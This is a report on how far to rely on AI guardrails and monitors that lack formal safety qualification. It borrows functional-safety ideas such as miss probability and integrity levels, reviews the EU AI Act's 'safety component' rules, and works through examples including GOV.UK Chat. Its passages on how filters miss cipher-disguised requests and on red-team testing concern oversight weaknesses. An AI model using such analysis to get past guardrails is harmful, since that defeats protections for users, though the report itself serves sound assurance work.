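# How far to rely on AI guardrails and monitors that have not been formally qualified

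## Safety functions, qualification and the guardrails on AI systems

Companies that deploy AI models usually add parts around the model to prevent harm. A guardrail checks the model's inputs, outputs or intended actions, and can block or change them. A monitor observes the model and raises an alarm or triggers some other response. Engineers in older industries have long fitted dangerous equipment with similar parts, such as the trip that shuts down a boiler or the device that stops a train at a red signal. Their discipline is called functional safety. *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines it as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of safety-related systems and other measures that reduce risk. The discipline has a procedure for deciding how far anyone may rely on such a part. Few AI guardrails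 have been through it, so people who build, buy or inspect them have to work out for themselves how far to rely on them.

### Hazard, demand and safe state

When a pump fills a tank with petrol, the petrol is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because its vapour can catch fire if it spills over the rim. Normally, a level gauge and a controller stop the pump in time. HSE calls this everyday equipment the basic process control system. HSE notes that its designers normally aim for flexible operation and maximum production rather than accident prevention, yet accidents often result from its failure. The owner therefore fits a separate switch near the top of the tank, which cuts the power to the pump and closes the inlet valve when the petrol reaches it.

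The switch, its wiring and the valve together carry out a safety function, which is meant to prevent or reduce harm from a stated hazard. A safety-related part is one whose failure can affect safety, whatever its purpose, though laws and industries use the term differently. Each time the petrol gets that high counts as a demand. In the safe state, the pump is off and the valve is shut.

Rausand's lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divide a system of this kind into detectors, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and actuating items such as valves or brakes. A fault anywhere in that chain can defeat the safety function. According to Rausand, the system must act when a demand occurs and must not activate when there is none. False activations also affect safety, because operators tend to disconnect a switch that repeatedly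 stops a pump for no reason.

The switch has to be separate because a stuck gauge is one of the more likely reasons for the petrol to rise too far. If the switch took its reading from the same gauge, a single fault would both let the petrol rise too far and stop the switch from working, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Switching a system off does not always make it safe. Rausand, following the standard's definition, points out that in some situations a safe state exists only as long as something keeps the equipment under control, as with an aircraft in flight. Something similar may be true of an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database.

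### Miss probability and the four levels

The miss probability is the chance that the function fails to act when a demand occurs; engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. Suppose that the petrol reaches the switch once every two years, and that the switch misses one demand in fifty. The tank then overflows about once a century. In symbols, with *d* for demands per year, *p* for the miss probability and *h* for harmful events per year:

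*h* = *d* × *p*

One divided by the miss probability is the risk reduction factor, here 50. (Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a supplier's page with extracts from official guidance, uses the same equation but attaches the name to *h*/*d*, which is the inverse.)

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, has four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand reproduces the bands below, and the matching factors come from *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture on the standard.

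| SIL | Low demand: average miss probability | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

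A safety function operates in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), an explainer from a certification company. If it has to act more often, it operates in high-demand mode. A function that holds equipment in its safe state all the time operates in continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives machinery speed control and furnace burner control as examples of continuous mode.

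The measure changes with the mode because the time between a fault and the next demand differs. A tank switch can stick and do no harm for a year or more, so a routine test has a fair chance of finding the fault before the next demand. A light beam that stops a metal press is needed every few minutes, whenever a hand reaches in. If the beam fails, somebody may lose a hand at the next reach, long before any test. For the press, the accident rate is therefore the rate of dangerous failures, regardless of the number of demands. The two columns give similar accident rates at around one demand a year. A miss probability of 0.1 then means an accident every ten years, and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, over the 8,760 hours in a year, means one every eleven.

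Guardrails on public AI services mostly belong in high-demand mode, since people send them harmful requests every day. But the hourly column suits a part that works until it breaks. A text filter that lets through 1% of harmful requests did so even when it was new, so *h* = *d* × *p* still applies to it, however frequent the demands. At 1,000 harmful requests a day, the filter would miss ten a day, or about 0.4 an hour. That is about 40,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1, which is 0.00001 an hour, though the comparison is rough because not every miss ends in harm. In low-demand mode, the same 1% would be at the better edge of SIL 1.

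### Random and systematic failures

The one-in-fifty figure for the tank switch could come from the following calculation. Floats corrode and relays stick at unpredictable times. Engineers call these random hardware failures and estimate their rate from the records of many similar parts. Suppose the switch sticks, unnoticed, about once in 25 years, and a technician lifts the float by hand once a year to see whether the pump stops. This check is a proof test, a periodic test for failures that normal operation would not reveal. A stuck switch stays stuck for half a year on average before the test reveals it. The switch is therefore stuck for about half a year in every 25, or 2% of the time, so a demand that arrives at a random moment has a one-in-fifty chance of coming while the switch is stuck. Testing twice a year would halve that chance.

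Suppose instead that the installer followed a wrong drawing and mounted the switch above the rim. The float moves freely and passes every test, but the tank overflows every time the switch is needed. This is a systematic failure. Rausand defines such a failure as one with a deterministic link to a certain cause, so that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. The triggers of such faults include a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, incomplete sensor readings and data entry mistakes, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational health and safety.

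Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and the same is true of a trained model. The server it runs on can still crash, and then it matters a good deal whether requests stop or pass through unchecked. Language models complicate this a little, because many of them choose their words partly at random and may catch a request on one try and miss it on the next. But that randomness is part of the design, so replacing hardware will not remove it.

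If a part fails on certain inputs and not on others, its miss probability depends on how often those inputs occur. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones, such as those written in a cipher. If one harmful request in a hundred is disguised, the overall miss probability is about 1.4% and the risk reduction factor is about 72. If half are disguised, the miss probability rises to 20.5% and the factor falls to just under 5, although the classifier has not changed. A reliability figure for software or a trained model therefore depends on the inputs as well as the part. Users trying to get past a guardrail choose those inputs, which does not happen with a physical hazard such as petrol.

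Even for conventional software, IEC 61508 does not require a measured probability of failure. The draft of its third edition, available in part as iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that "the probability of occurrence of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified". Developers may still claim to have reached the target figure if they have met all the requirements, which rest on industrial experience and judgement. A SIL 2 claim for software is therefore largely a claim about how it was developed, and one can fairly object that this is a convention rather than a measurement. Guardrails tend to come with a catch rate on some test set and little information about how they were developed, but neither kind of evidence gives the probability of failure in service.

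### What qualification adds to "it works"

Qualification is a documented judgement, against set criteria, that a part is fit for a stated safety function at a stated level of reliability. A part used in a safety function without such a judgement is an unqualified component, however well it works. Some unqualified components are very likely better than some qualified ones, but an outsider has no reason to believe it.

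That reason begins with a specification, which Rausand divides into what the function has to do and how probable it must be that the function does it. Both parts are needed to judge whether the function is fit for its purpose. For the tank, the requirements might be to stop the inflow within twenty seconds of the level reaching 95%, and to fail on no more than one demand in fifty.

Controlled development comes next. For process plants, HSE lists the steps in order: assess the hazards, allocate the risk reduction among the protective measures, specify the function, design it, install and validate it, proof-test it in service, manage every modification, and decommission it. Each step produces documents that someone else can check.

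The amount of evidence required rises with the risk, and a low failure rate alone is not enough. IEC 61508 limits the SIL that can be claimed for a design according to its redundancy and its safe failure fraction, the share of hardware failures that are either harmless or caught by the system's own diagnostics. In the tables that Rausand reproduces, no SIL can be claimed for a complex subsystem with no redundancy and a safe failure fraction under 60%. In the 2025 draft, the target for a single system also cannot be lower than a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ or, in the other modes, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The draft describes these as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

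Last, people with some independence from the project judge the result. HSE describes functional safety assessment as the process for judging the safety a system has achieved, and the draft contains new requirements on how independent the verifiers, validators, auditors and assessors must be. Developers can present their evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

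A SIL applies to a whole safety function. Developers can apply the standard to a component, but under the draft the component gets no final SIL, so buying a well-documented classifier does not by itself give the buyer a SIL 2 function. A function's credit is the risk reduction that an assessor allows it to count for. Somebody has to argue for a figure for an unqualified component, and that figure may be a factor of one, which is no credit. Systems without a SIL can still receive some credit, since HSE's list of measures that can share in the risk reduction includes instrumented systems "of low / undefined safety integrity".

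### The parts commonly added to AI systems

Seven kinds of part account for most of what deployers add:

- A rule filter compares text with fixed patterns, such as banned words or the format of a card number, and stops whatever matches.
- A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to score text or images for a given kind of harm, and ordinary code blocks anything that scores above a threshold.
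- A model used as a judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions together with another model's input or output, and returns a verdict.
- A gate on actions sits between an AI agent (a model that can operate software tools) and its tools, and holds back any command that is off a permitted list or over a limit.
- Network isolation confines the model to an environment whose outside connections the operator has cut, or narrowed to a few approved addresses.
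- A monitor of a model's written reasoning passes the working notes that the model produces before it answers or acts to a classifier or a second model, which flags signs of a harmful plan.
- Human review puts selected outputs or actions in front of a person who can approve, stop or report them.

The model itself, with whatever training it has had in refusing harmful requests, takes roughly the place of the tank's ordinary gauge and controller.

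Rausand's division of a safety function into detector, logic and actuator is a useful check on this list. A classifier detects and scores, but the function also needs a considered threshold and the code that blocks. A monitor that sends its alarms to an unread mailbox has no actuator. Rausand counts alarms as a layer of protection when they come with a defined operator response, and HSE wants the human factors of an alarm designed as carefully as its electronics.

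### Why most of them are unqualified

Rule filters, action gates and network isolation remain unqualified mostly because nobody has done the work. They consist of conventional software and network settings, and IEC 61508 has a part on how to develop software for safety functions. But teams usually assemble them from general-purpose components whose makers had no particular hazard in mind and kept no safety file. IEC publications are also only recommendations until a regulator, an insurer or a customer insists on them, and nobody yet does for the typical chatbot or coding agent. The standard mainly covers injury to people and damage to the environment, while many guardrails exist to prevent fraud or the leak of private data.

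Trained classifiers and judge models are harder to qualify because the methods for doing so are incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says at the outset that there is little information on specifying, designing and verifying functionally safe AI systems. The verification problems it lists include the lack of an advance specification, limited test coverage and drift over time. "Level above 95%" is a specification, but "harmful request" is a label that two careful reviewers may apply differently. A learned model is also wrong wherever its training data left out important cases, and further training on common cases can make it worse on rare and critical ones. If the developer keeps improving the model in service, its behaviour moves away from what the testers evaluated.

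The standards are slowly being updated to cover AI. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), a catalogue entry, gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1 of the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the new edition. The 2025 draft of the third edition grades AI software into classes, an idea that TR 5469 ties to how far AI technology can comply with existing functional safety standards. The draft applies to class I and, with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model acting as a judge would probably be in class III. The outline of TS 22440 at BSI, the British standards body, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety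 functions that keep an AI system safe. An action gate in plain code, with a short list of permitted commands, fits the conventional description and may be the closest to qualification of all the parts listed.

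## Deciding whether an added part is a safety function or only safety-related

An AI deployment also contains parts that are not usually called guardrails, such as a document index, a usage log or a spending limit. Some of them can contribute to harm when they fail. An assessor has to classify the parts before collecting evidence, because a safety function needs different evidence from a part that is only safety-related.

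The petrol tank's high-level switch is a safety function because it exists to prevent a spill. The ordinary gauge exists to get the tank filled, but it is safety-related because the petrol can rise too far when it sticks. In the equation *h* = *d* × *p*, the gauge largely sets the number of demands, *d*, and the switch sets the miss probability, *p*. The tank's owner has to show that the switch acts when the petrol reaches it. For the gauge, the owner has to show how often it sticks and that the switch still works when it does. If the gauge goes from sticking once every two years to sticking twice a year, spills go from one a century to one every 25 years, even with the same switch.

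The owner can misclassify either part. If the owner treats the switch as only safety-related, nobody measures its miss probability, although everyone relies on it. If the owner treats the gauge as a safety function, they may credit it with preventing spills that it causes. Under IEC 61508, the owner cannot claim that ordinary controls fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless the owner develops them to the standard as a safety-related system.

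### The same words in other industries

Engineers in different industries use these terms in ways that partly conflict.

| Text | Term | Meaning | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 (European railways) | Safety function | A function whose sole purpose is to ensure safety | Purpose |
| EN 50126 | Safety-related | Carrying responsibility for safety | Effect on safety, whatever the purpose |
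| IEC 61508 (general) | Safety-related system | A system whose designated job is to carry out safety functions reliably enough | Purpose |
| ISO 12100 (machinery) | Safety function | A function whose failure can immediately increase the risk | Effect of failure |
| Safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Safety-related item | An item that is important to safety but belongs to no safety system | Rank, below the safety systems |
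| US nuclear regulations | Safety-related equipment | Equipment that must keep working during and after the accidents for which the plant's designers had to plan | Role in an accident, at the highest rank |

The railway examples are closest to how this report uses the two terms. A device that stops a train at a red signal exists only for safety, so it is a safety function. Door controls exist to let passengers on and off, but they are safety-related because doors that open while the train is moving fast can kill.

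In IEC 61508, a safety-related system is the equipment that carries out the safety functions. By this definition, a petrol gauge is not a safety-related system, even though its failure affects safety.

Under the machinery definition, a function can be a safety function whatever its purpose. The speed control of a grinding machine serves to produce a smooth surface, but it is a safety function if the wheel can burst from running too fast. The definition covers only functions whose failure "immediately" raises the risk, so it excludes a counter that tells the owner when to replace the wheel, because the risk rises only gradually if the counter fails.

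The nuclear meanings of "safety-related" are the easiest to confuse. The IAEA ranks a "safety-related" pump below the systems that shut down and cool the reactor, whereas the US regulator puts it in the class with the strictest requirements. Anyone who finds the term in a supplier's data sheet has to ask which standard the supplier meant.

### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a component of a product or of an AI system is a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function for that product or system, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation uses the same term more narrowly, requiring both that the maker intended the component for a safety function and that its failure would endanger people.

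In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition so that a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators explain in Recital 7, part of the regulation's preamble, that the old wording left providers (the companies that supply AI systems) unsure whether their systems qualified and risked making the high-risk category too broad. The recital leaves it to the provider to determine a system's purpose. It excludes systems that serve only user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or the quality control of things unrelated to safety. A system also does not qualify merely because it is built into a regulated product.

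The amendment put this exclusion into a new Article 6(1a), which covers AI systems "solely used" for such purposes. Article 6(1b) reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Unlike Article 3(14), Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so it is unclear how the law treats an efficiency tool whose failure could wreck a building without injuring anyone.

The most detailed official reading so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It dates from May and quotes the definition as it stood before the amendment, but it interprets "safety function" in much the same terms as recital 7. The Commission lists four kinds of preventive function:

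- detecting situations that may lead to physical harm or damage;
- detecting that a part needs maintenance or inspection, where neglect could cause harm;
- preventing harm directly, for example by refusing to let a system start after abnormal behaviour;
- supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The added part's mitigating functions are to limit harm, to reduce the consequences of harm (for example by triggering a safe stop) and to control another system that performs a safety function.

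The list includes supervision, which matters for AI deployments because teams often add one model to check another. On the Commission's reading, an AI system that monitors in real time whether a safety component is working has a safety function itself, even if it never acts on the hazard. Detection also counts, even if the system can't intervene, so the list is broader than the engineering concept of a safety function as a complete chain of detector, logic and actuator.

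The Commission's main example for the failure test is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI system to produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, the system is a safety component. A system that only schedules heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, as long as its failure leads to nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill.

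The draft also lists the evidence for each test. Instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional materials show what the provider intended the part to do. The system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes show what would happen if the part failed. A buyer who receives only a brochure can therefore judge what a part is for, but not how dangerous its failure would be.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Legal 500's note for businesses, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the consultation closed in July and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November.

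### Why most chatbot guardrails are not high-risk systems

The AI Act's heavier duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a safety component is high-risk only if the product it serves meets two conditions.

The product must fall under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which include laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, vehicles and aircraft. Machinery is still listed, but under the amendment most of the requirements will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission has to update in time for August 2028.

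The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements. In its draft, the Commission interprets this condition as also covering products whose manufacturers may check their own work only if they apply harmonised standards, which are officially recognised European standards. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as materially broader than many businesses will have expected. Under recital 20 of the amending regulation, manufacturers keep their choice of procedure where the product law gives them one. Together, these texts suggest that a toy maker could avoid the outside body and still have a high-risk AI system in its toy.

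Website chatbots and coding agents are normally not Annex I products. A chatbot's output filter may well be a safety component, because Article 3(14) also covers components of AI systems, and the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A filter that stops a companion chatbot from encouraging self-harm plausibly passes the purpose test. But if no Annex I product is involved, the filter is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The draft guidelines do not discuss chatbot guardrails, so this is an inference from the conditions and not an official position. The same filter in a talking toy could be high-risk, even if its provider supplied it as an add-on or a remote service.

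The part must also be an AI system itself. The European Commission notes in the general part of the draft that not every software application meets the Act's definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. An action gate that compares commands with a fixed list probably does not do this, so it may not be a high-risk AI system even if it is the most important protection in a deployment.

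Some guardrails may also count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which covers AI safety components in the management of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies. Osborne Clarke explain that this applies where the deployer is a critical entity under EU law. A trained monitor on an agent that helps to run a city's water supply could qualify.

For parts that qualify, the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 under Annex III and 2 August 2028 under Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last revised in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. A filter outside the high-risk category can still matter legally, because Article 5 now bans some image generators that lack adequate safeguards, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)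 explains.

### How far the failure test makes up for declared intention

Suppose a company sells a classifier that blocks advice on self-harm. The classifier passes the purpose test if the company's materials describe it as a tool for protecting users, but not if they describe it as a tool for "content quality", even though missing a harmful message would do the same damage in either case.

Intention is still worth considering, because almost everything in a product, including the power supply, affects safety if one traces the consequences far enough. A stated purpose also gives an assessor something to test. Without one, the assessor has no specified hazard or demand against which to measure the probability of a miss. IEC 61508 also depends on somebody designating a system as safety-related. The weakness in the AI Act is that the company declaring the purpose also bears the cost of doing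 so.

The Act limits what a provider can declare, because it derives the intended purpose from the instructions, the sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation together. The European Commission adds that, for high-risk uses in general, a provider cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A provider would therefore struggle to advertise a classifier as protection against self-harm and call it a quality tool in the manual. But a provider that makes no safety claims in any of its materials can still avoid the purpose test.

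The failure test addresses such cases, and it works well for parts that control something dangerous. The European Commission cites a lift's door timing, a car's lane assistance and a crop sprayer's targeting. Providers may have intended these for efficiency or comfort, but all of them can injure people when they malfunction.

A text filter is a harder case because a broken filter adds no danger of its own and only lets through what the model has already written. The draft probably covers this, since it counts false negatives as failures and treats preventing a protective response as a form of endangerment. But it also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, without settling what baseline to use. A broken filter increases the risk compared with a working one, but not compared with having no filter, unless people rely on it, for instance by giving an agent wider permissions. A provider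 could therefore argue that the baseline should be no filter.

The test has other limits. Providers classify their own systems, subject to supervision by the authorities, so they also do the failure analysis. In the draft, a system qualifies if its failure "could" endanger people and the possibility is more than theoretical, while the new Article 6(1b) requires that it "would". Purely financial loss and damage to reputation do not count, which probably excludes many filters against fraud or data leaks. The failure test therefore makes up for much of the weakness when applied to machines and vehicles, but for rather little of it when applied to text guardrails.

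A company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A classifier vendor that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore leave the buyer to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's documentation.

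For engineering purposes, an assessor can disregard the supplier's label and look at the deployer's argument that the deployment is safe enough. A part is a safety function if the deployer relies on it in that argument to act against a stated hazard, and safety-related if the deployer assumes only that it will not go wrong in some harmful way. A part whose failure would not affect the argument is neither.

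### Five parts of one deployment

Imagine a heating company with an AI agent that answers customers' questions about their gas boilers and can restart a boiler remotely. The company has added five parts.

The output filter is a small trained classifier that reads each draft answer and blocks any that tells a customer to open the burner compartment or loosen a gas pipe. The hazard is a gas leak or carbon monoxide poisoning. A demand occurs whenever the model drafts such advice, and the company relies on the filter to keep that advice from reaching the customer. The filter is therefore a safety function, and the company needs evidence of the probability that it misses a dangerous answer. It probably falls outside Article 6(1), because it checks the assistant's text and is not part of the boiler.

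The retrieval index holds the boiler manuals that the agent searches before it answers. Its purpose is to make the answers accurate, but an outdated manual may lead the agent to direct a customer to the wrong valve, so the index is safety-related. Suppose the agent drafts 20 dangerous answers a month and the filter misses 5% of them, so one reaches a customer. If a bad update to the index raises the number of dangerous drafts to 80, four reach customers, even though the filter still misses only 5%. The company needs to control which manuals go into the index and run a check after every update. If the filter also uses the index to look up forbidden steps, the index becomes part of the safety function, and one bad file could both cause dangerous advice and stop the filter from catching it.

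Whether the usage logger matters to safety depends on what the log is used for. The company installed it for billing, and if that were its only use, it would be neither a safety function nor safety-related, because losing a day of billing records would not injure anyone. But the safety team also reads a sample of the log each month to look for dangerous answers that the filter missed. Missing records could keep the team from noticing that the filter has become worse, so the logger is safety-related. It would not meet the machinery definition of a safety function, because its failure does not raise the risk immediately. If the company later connected the log to a program that suspended the agent after a suspicious sequence of commands, the logger would become the detector of a safety function.

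The action gate is ordinary code that blocks remote restarts once the boiler has locked itself out three times in a day, until an engineer has visited. It is a safety function, and the easiest of the five to specify, but it is probably not an AI system. If the company replaced it with a trained model that predicted from sensor readings whether a restart was safe, the model would closely resemble the Commission's example of AI that prevents a system from starting up. Gas appliances are on the Annex I list, so the new model could well be high-risk, even if it ran on the company's servers.

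The cost limiter is the hardest part to classify. It stops any agent that has used more than €20 of computing in a day. The finance department wanted it for the budget, but it also stops agents stuck in a loop, and the engineers have begun to rely on it for that. Their reliance makes it a safety function as well as a budget tool. If it were an AI system, Article 6(1a) would not exclude it, since it no longer serves efficiency alone.

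It is also a poor safety function, because €20 has no connection with the hazard. If each restart command costs one cent, a runaway agent can send 2,000 of them before the limiter acts. The finance department might raise the limit to €200 in a cold week without asking anyone, which would allow 20,000. The company would do better to add a separate limit on restart commands, say five an hour, and to specify and test that as the safety function. It could then give the cost limiter no credit. The cost limiter would still be safety-related, because it might stop an agent that has switched off a boiler but not yet switched it back on, in a house where the pipes are about to freeze.

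## Specifying the function and setting its target

Once an assessor has classified a part as a safety function, somebody has to specify what it must do and how often it may fail. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning came next, at 20%. The sample is small and old, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the 1995 analysis unchanged because HSE considered its lessons still valid. *What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that omissions matter so much in process plants because nobody designs for a requirement that is missing from the specification, and nobody tests it later.

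### The fields of a usable specification

The first edition of IEC 61511-1, the process-industry standard from the body that publishes IEC 61508, lists 27 items for a specification (IEC, 2003). Many concern valves and wiring. The eight fields below, adapted from that list, cover most of what an AI guardrail needs. The last column describes an invented medicines assistant that answers patients' questions about their doses, with a separate check that examines each draft answer before the patient sees it.

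| Field | Petrol tank switch | Check on the medicines assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Spilled petrol catches fire | A patient takes a harmful dose on the assistant's advice |
| Demand | The level reaches 95% | A draft gives a dose outside the limits on the approved dose list for that patient |
| What the part can observe | The position of a float | The question, the draft, and the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines |
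| Response | Cut the pump's power and close the inlet valve | Withhold the draft and alert a pharmacist |
| Safe state | Pump off, valve shut | No dose on the screen, and a way to reach a pharmacist at once |
| Time allowed | 20 seconds | 3 seconds, during which the patient sees nothing |
| Conditions of use | Petrol only, at the pump's normal rate | Questions typed in English about medicines on the list |
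| When the part itself is down | Stop filling until a technician has repaired it | Withhold every answer that contains a dose |

Even a text filter needs a carefully chosen safe state. A parent may need to know immediately whether to give a child a second adrenaline injection, and a blank screen could do as much harm as a wrong answer. The invented specification therefore includes a pharmacist whom the patient can reach at once.

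The time limit has to cover the slowest responses, because an average can hide them. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which assesses language models as car controllers, reports tolerable average response times in some configurations. It still classes the slowest responses as a hazardous failure, since a car that brakes promptly on average can brake too late once.

Teams can easily forget the last field. Under IEC 61511-1, when operators detect a dangerous fault in a part that has no backup, they can either put the plant into its safe state or, as long as other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working part did, repair the part within a set time. For the medicines assistant, the second option could mean that pharmacists read every draft, which at a million answers a year is about 2,700 a day. If the specification leaves the field blank, the outcome depends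 on how a programmer happened to handle a timeout, and the software may send the answer unchecked.

IEC also includes a maximum rate of false trips, and rules for bypassing the function and for ending the bypass. Jahanian would add "negative" requirements, which state what the system must not do. In his experience, specifications in the process industry rarely contain them. For the medicines check, a negative requirement might be that it must never withhold the instruction to call an ambulance.

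No single party can fill in all the fields. A company that sells a ready-made classifier, for example, cannot know how many dangerous drafts a particular assistant will produce. Jahanian suggests that the plant's owner start by entering the hazards and safe states, that the supplier add the technical detail as the design progresses, and that each review the other's entries. The Western Australian Government's *Reference Architecture*, which gives guidance on AI in public services, similarly calls for an accountable owner, a list of excluded uses and a way to carry on working without the AI before anyone starts building.

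### Why "block unsafe content" is not a specification

Many guardrails consist of a language model with a written instruction such as "block unsafe content". This instruction specifies the response but none of the other seven fields. Because it doesn't define "unsafe", reviewers may not agree on how many demands there were or how many the guardrail missed. Better wording would help, but the prompt would still not cover timeouts.

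Researchers who test AI agents often work with equally vague requirements. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents. Of these, 61% stated no requirement and another 24% gave only a general goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Only seven of the 80 contained rules that somebody could check against a record of the agent's actions, such as a rule that an airline's agent cannot change a booking once the passenger has flown part of it.

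In one of the test sets, the agent is supposed to refuse a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, but answer a nearly identical question. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the intended rule and concluded that no single requirement fitted both cases. Test sets reflect researchers' interests, and companies may well write better rules for their own products. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence about how well a guardrail handles any stated hazard.

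### The output guardrail of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions from the British government's published guidance. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) is the record of a decision the chatbot's developers made in July 2024. According to the government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework*, such a record captures a significant design decision, so it would be unfair to expect a complete safety specification. It does explain why the team chose this guardrail and what they postponed.

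A red team, testers who try to make a system misbehave, had drawn problematic answers from the chatbot. The developers did not believe they could prevent these by rewording the model's instructions. They considered three designs: a separate model call for each rule, a single call for all the rules, and a model trained further for the task. They chose a single call to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to check each answer after the chatbot had written it. If the answer broke any rule, the user would get one general message.

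The record cites testing with "good results for accuracy" and lower cost and delay than separate calls. It contains no figures and refers to another document for details. The developers wanted to meet the date of a live pilot, so they left several matters for later:

- assessing the guardrail's accuracy;
- deciding which rules should take precedence;
- finding out how often it blocked acceptable answers.

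They also dropped the specially trained model, and with it any comparison based on evidence. They accepted that the guardrail would miss some inappropriate answers, which they called "acceptable in a closed pilot". Of the eight fields, the record specifies what the check reads and how it responds. It sets no target for misses and no time limit, and it doesn't cover failed calls to GPT-4o.

Accepting misses was reasonable for a small pilot, but the chatbot is now a public service. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions within weeks of a quiet launch in March 2026. The developers had improved the guardrails by then. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (Government Digital Service, last updated April 2026) describes one check for users' attempts to trick the chatbot and another that compares each answer with numbered rules on matters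 such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record from DSIT dated October 2025, names a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, and confirms that users see an answer only once it has passed.

The published evidence on guardrail misses still doesn't include a rate. According to DSIT's record, the guardrails will "very likely" detect personal data in an answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes them as significantly reducing risks. *Government launches AI chatbot*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a 90% figure from final testing, but this is the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, so the guardrail's miss probability can't be derived from it.

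### Which rules software can enforce at run time

Some requirements are too vague for any check to enforce while the system is running. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to identify them. The designer first rewrites each requirement as seven entries: who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, under what precondition, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves and who is accountable. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is easy to rewrite this way. A purchasing agent creates an order, software looks the vendor up on a list, allows or denies the order and signs a log entry, and the procurement department owns the rule.

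The designer then considers six criteria. A rule suits run-time enforcement if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action happens;
- software can observe the necessary facts in advance;
- the rule is precise;
- applying it takes little human judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the outcome can go into a log that shows who or what was responsible.

Koch applies these criteria to the invented purchasing agent. The requirement for human approval of purchases above €5,000 meets them easily. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" fails because there is no precise test for fairness at the moment of ranking, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. A requirement that every action be replayable falls in between, since the logging happens at run time and the replay afterwards. The criteria come from argument and earlier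 literature, and Koch did not test them on a deployed system.

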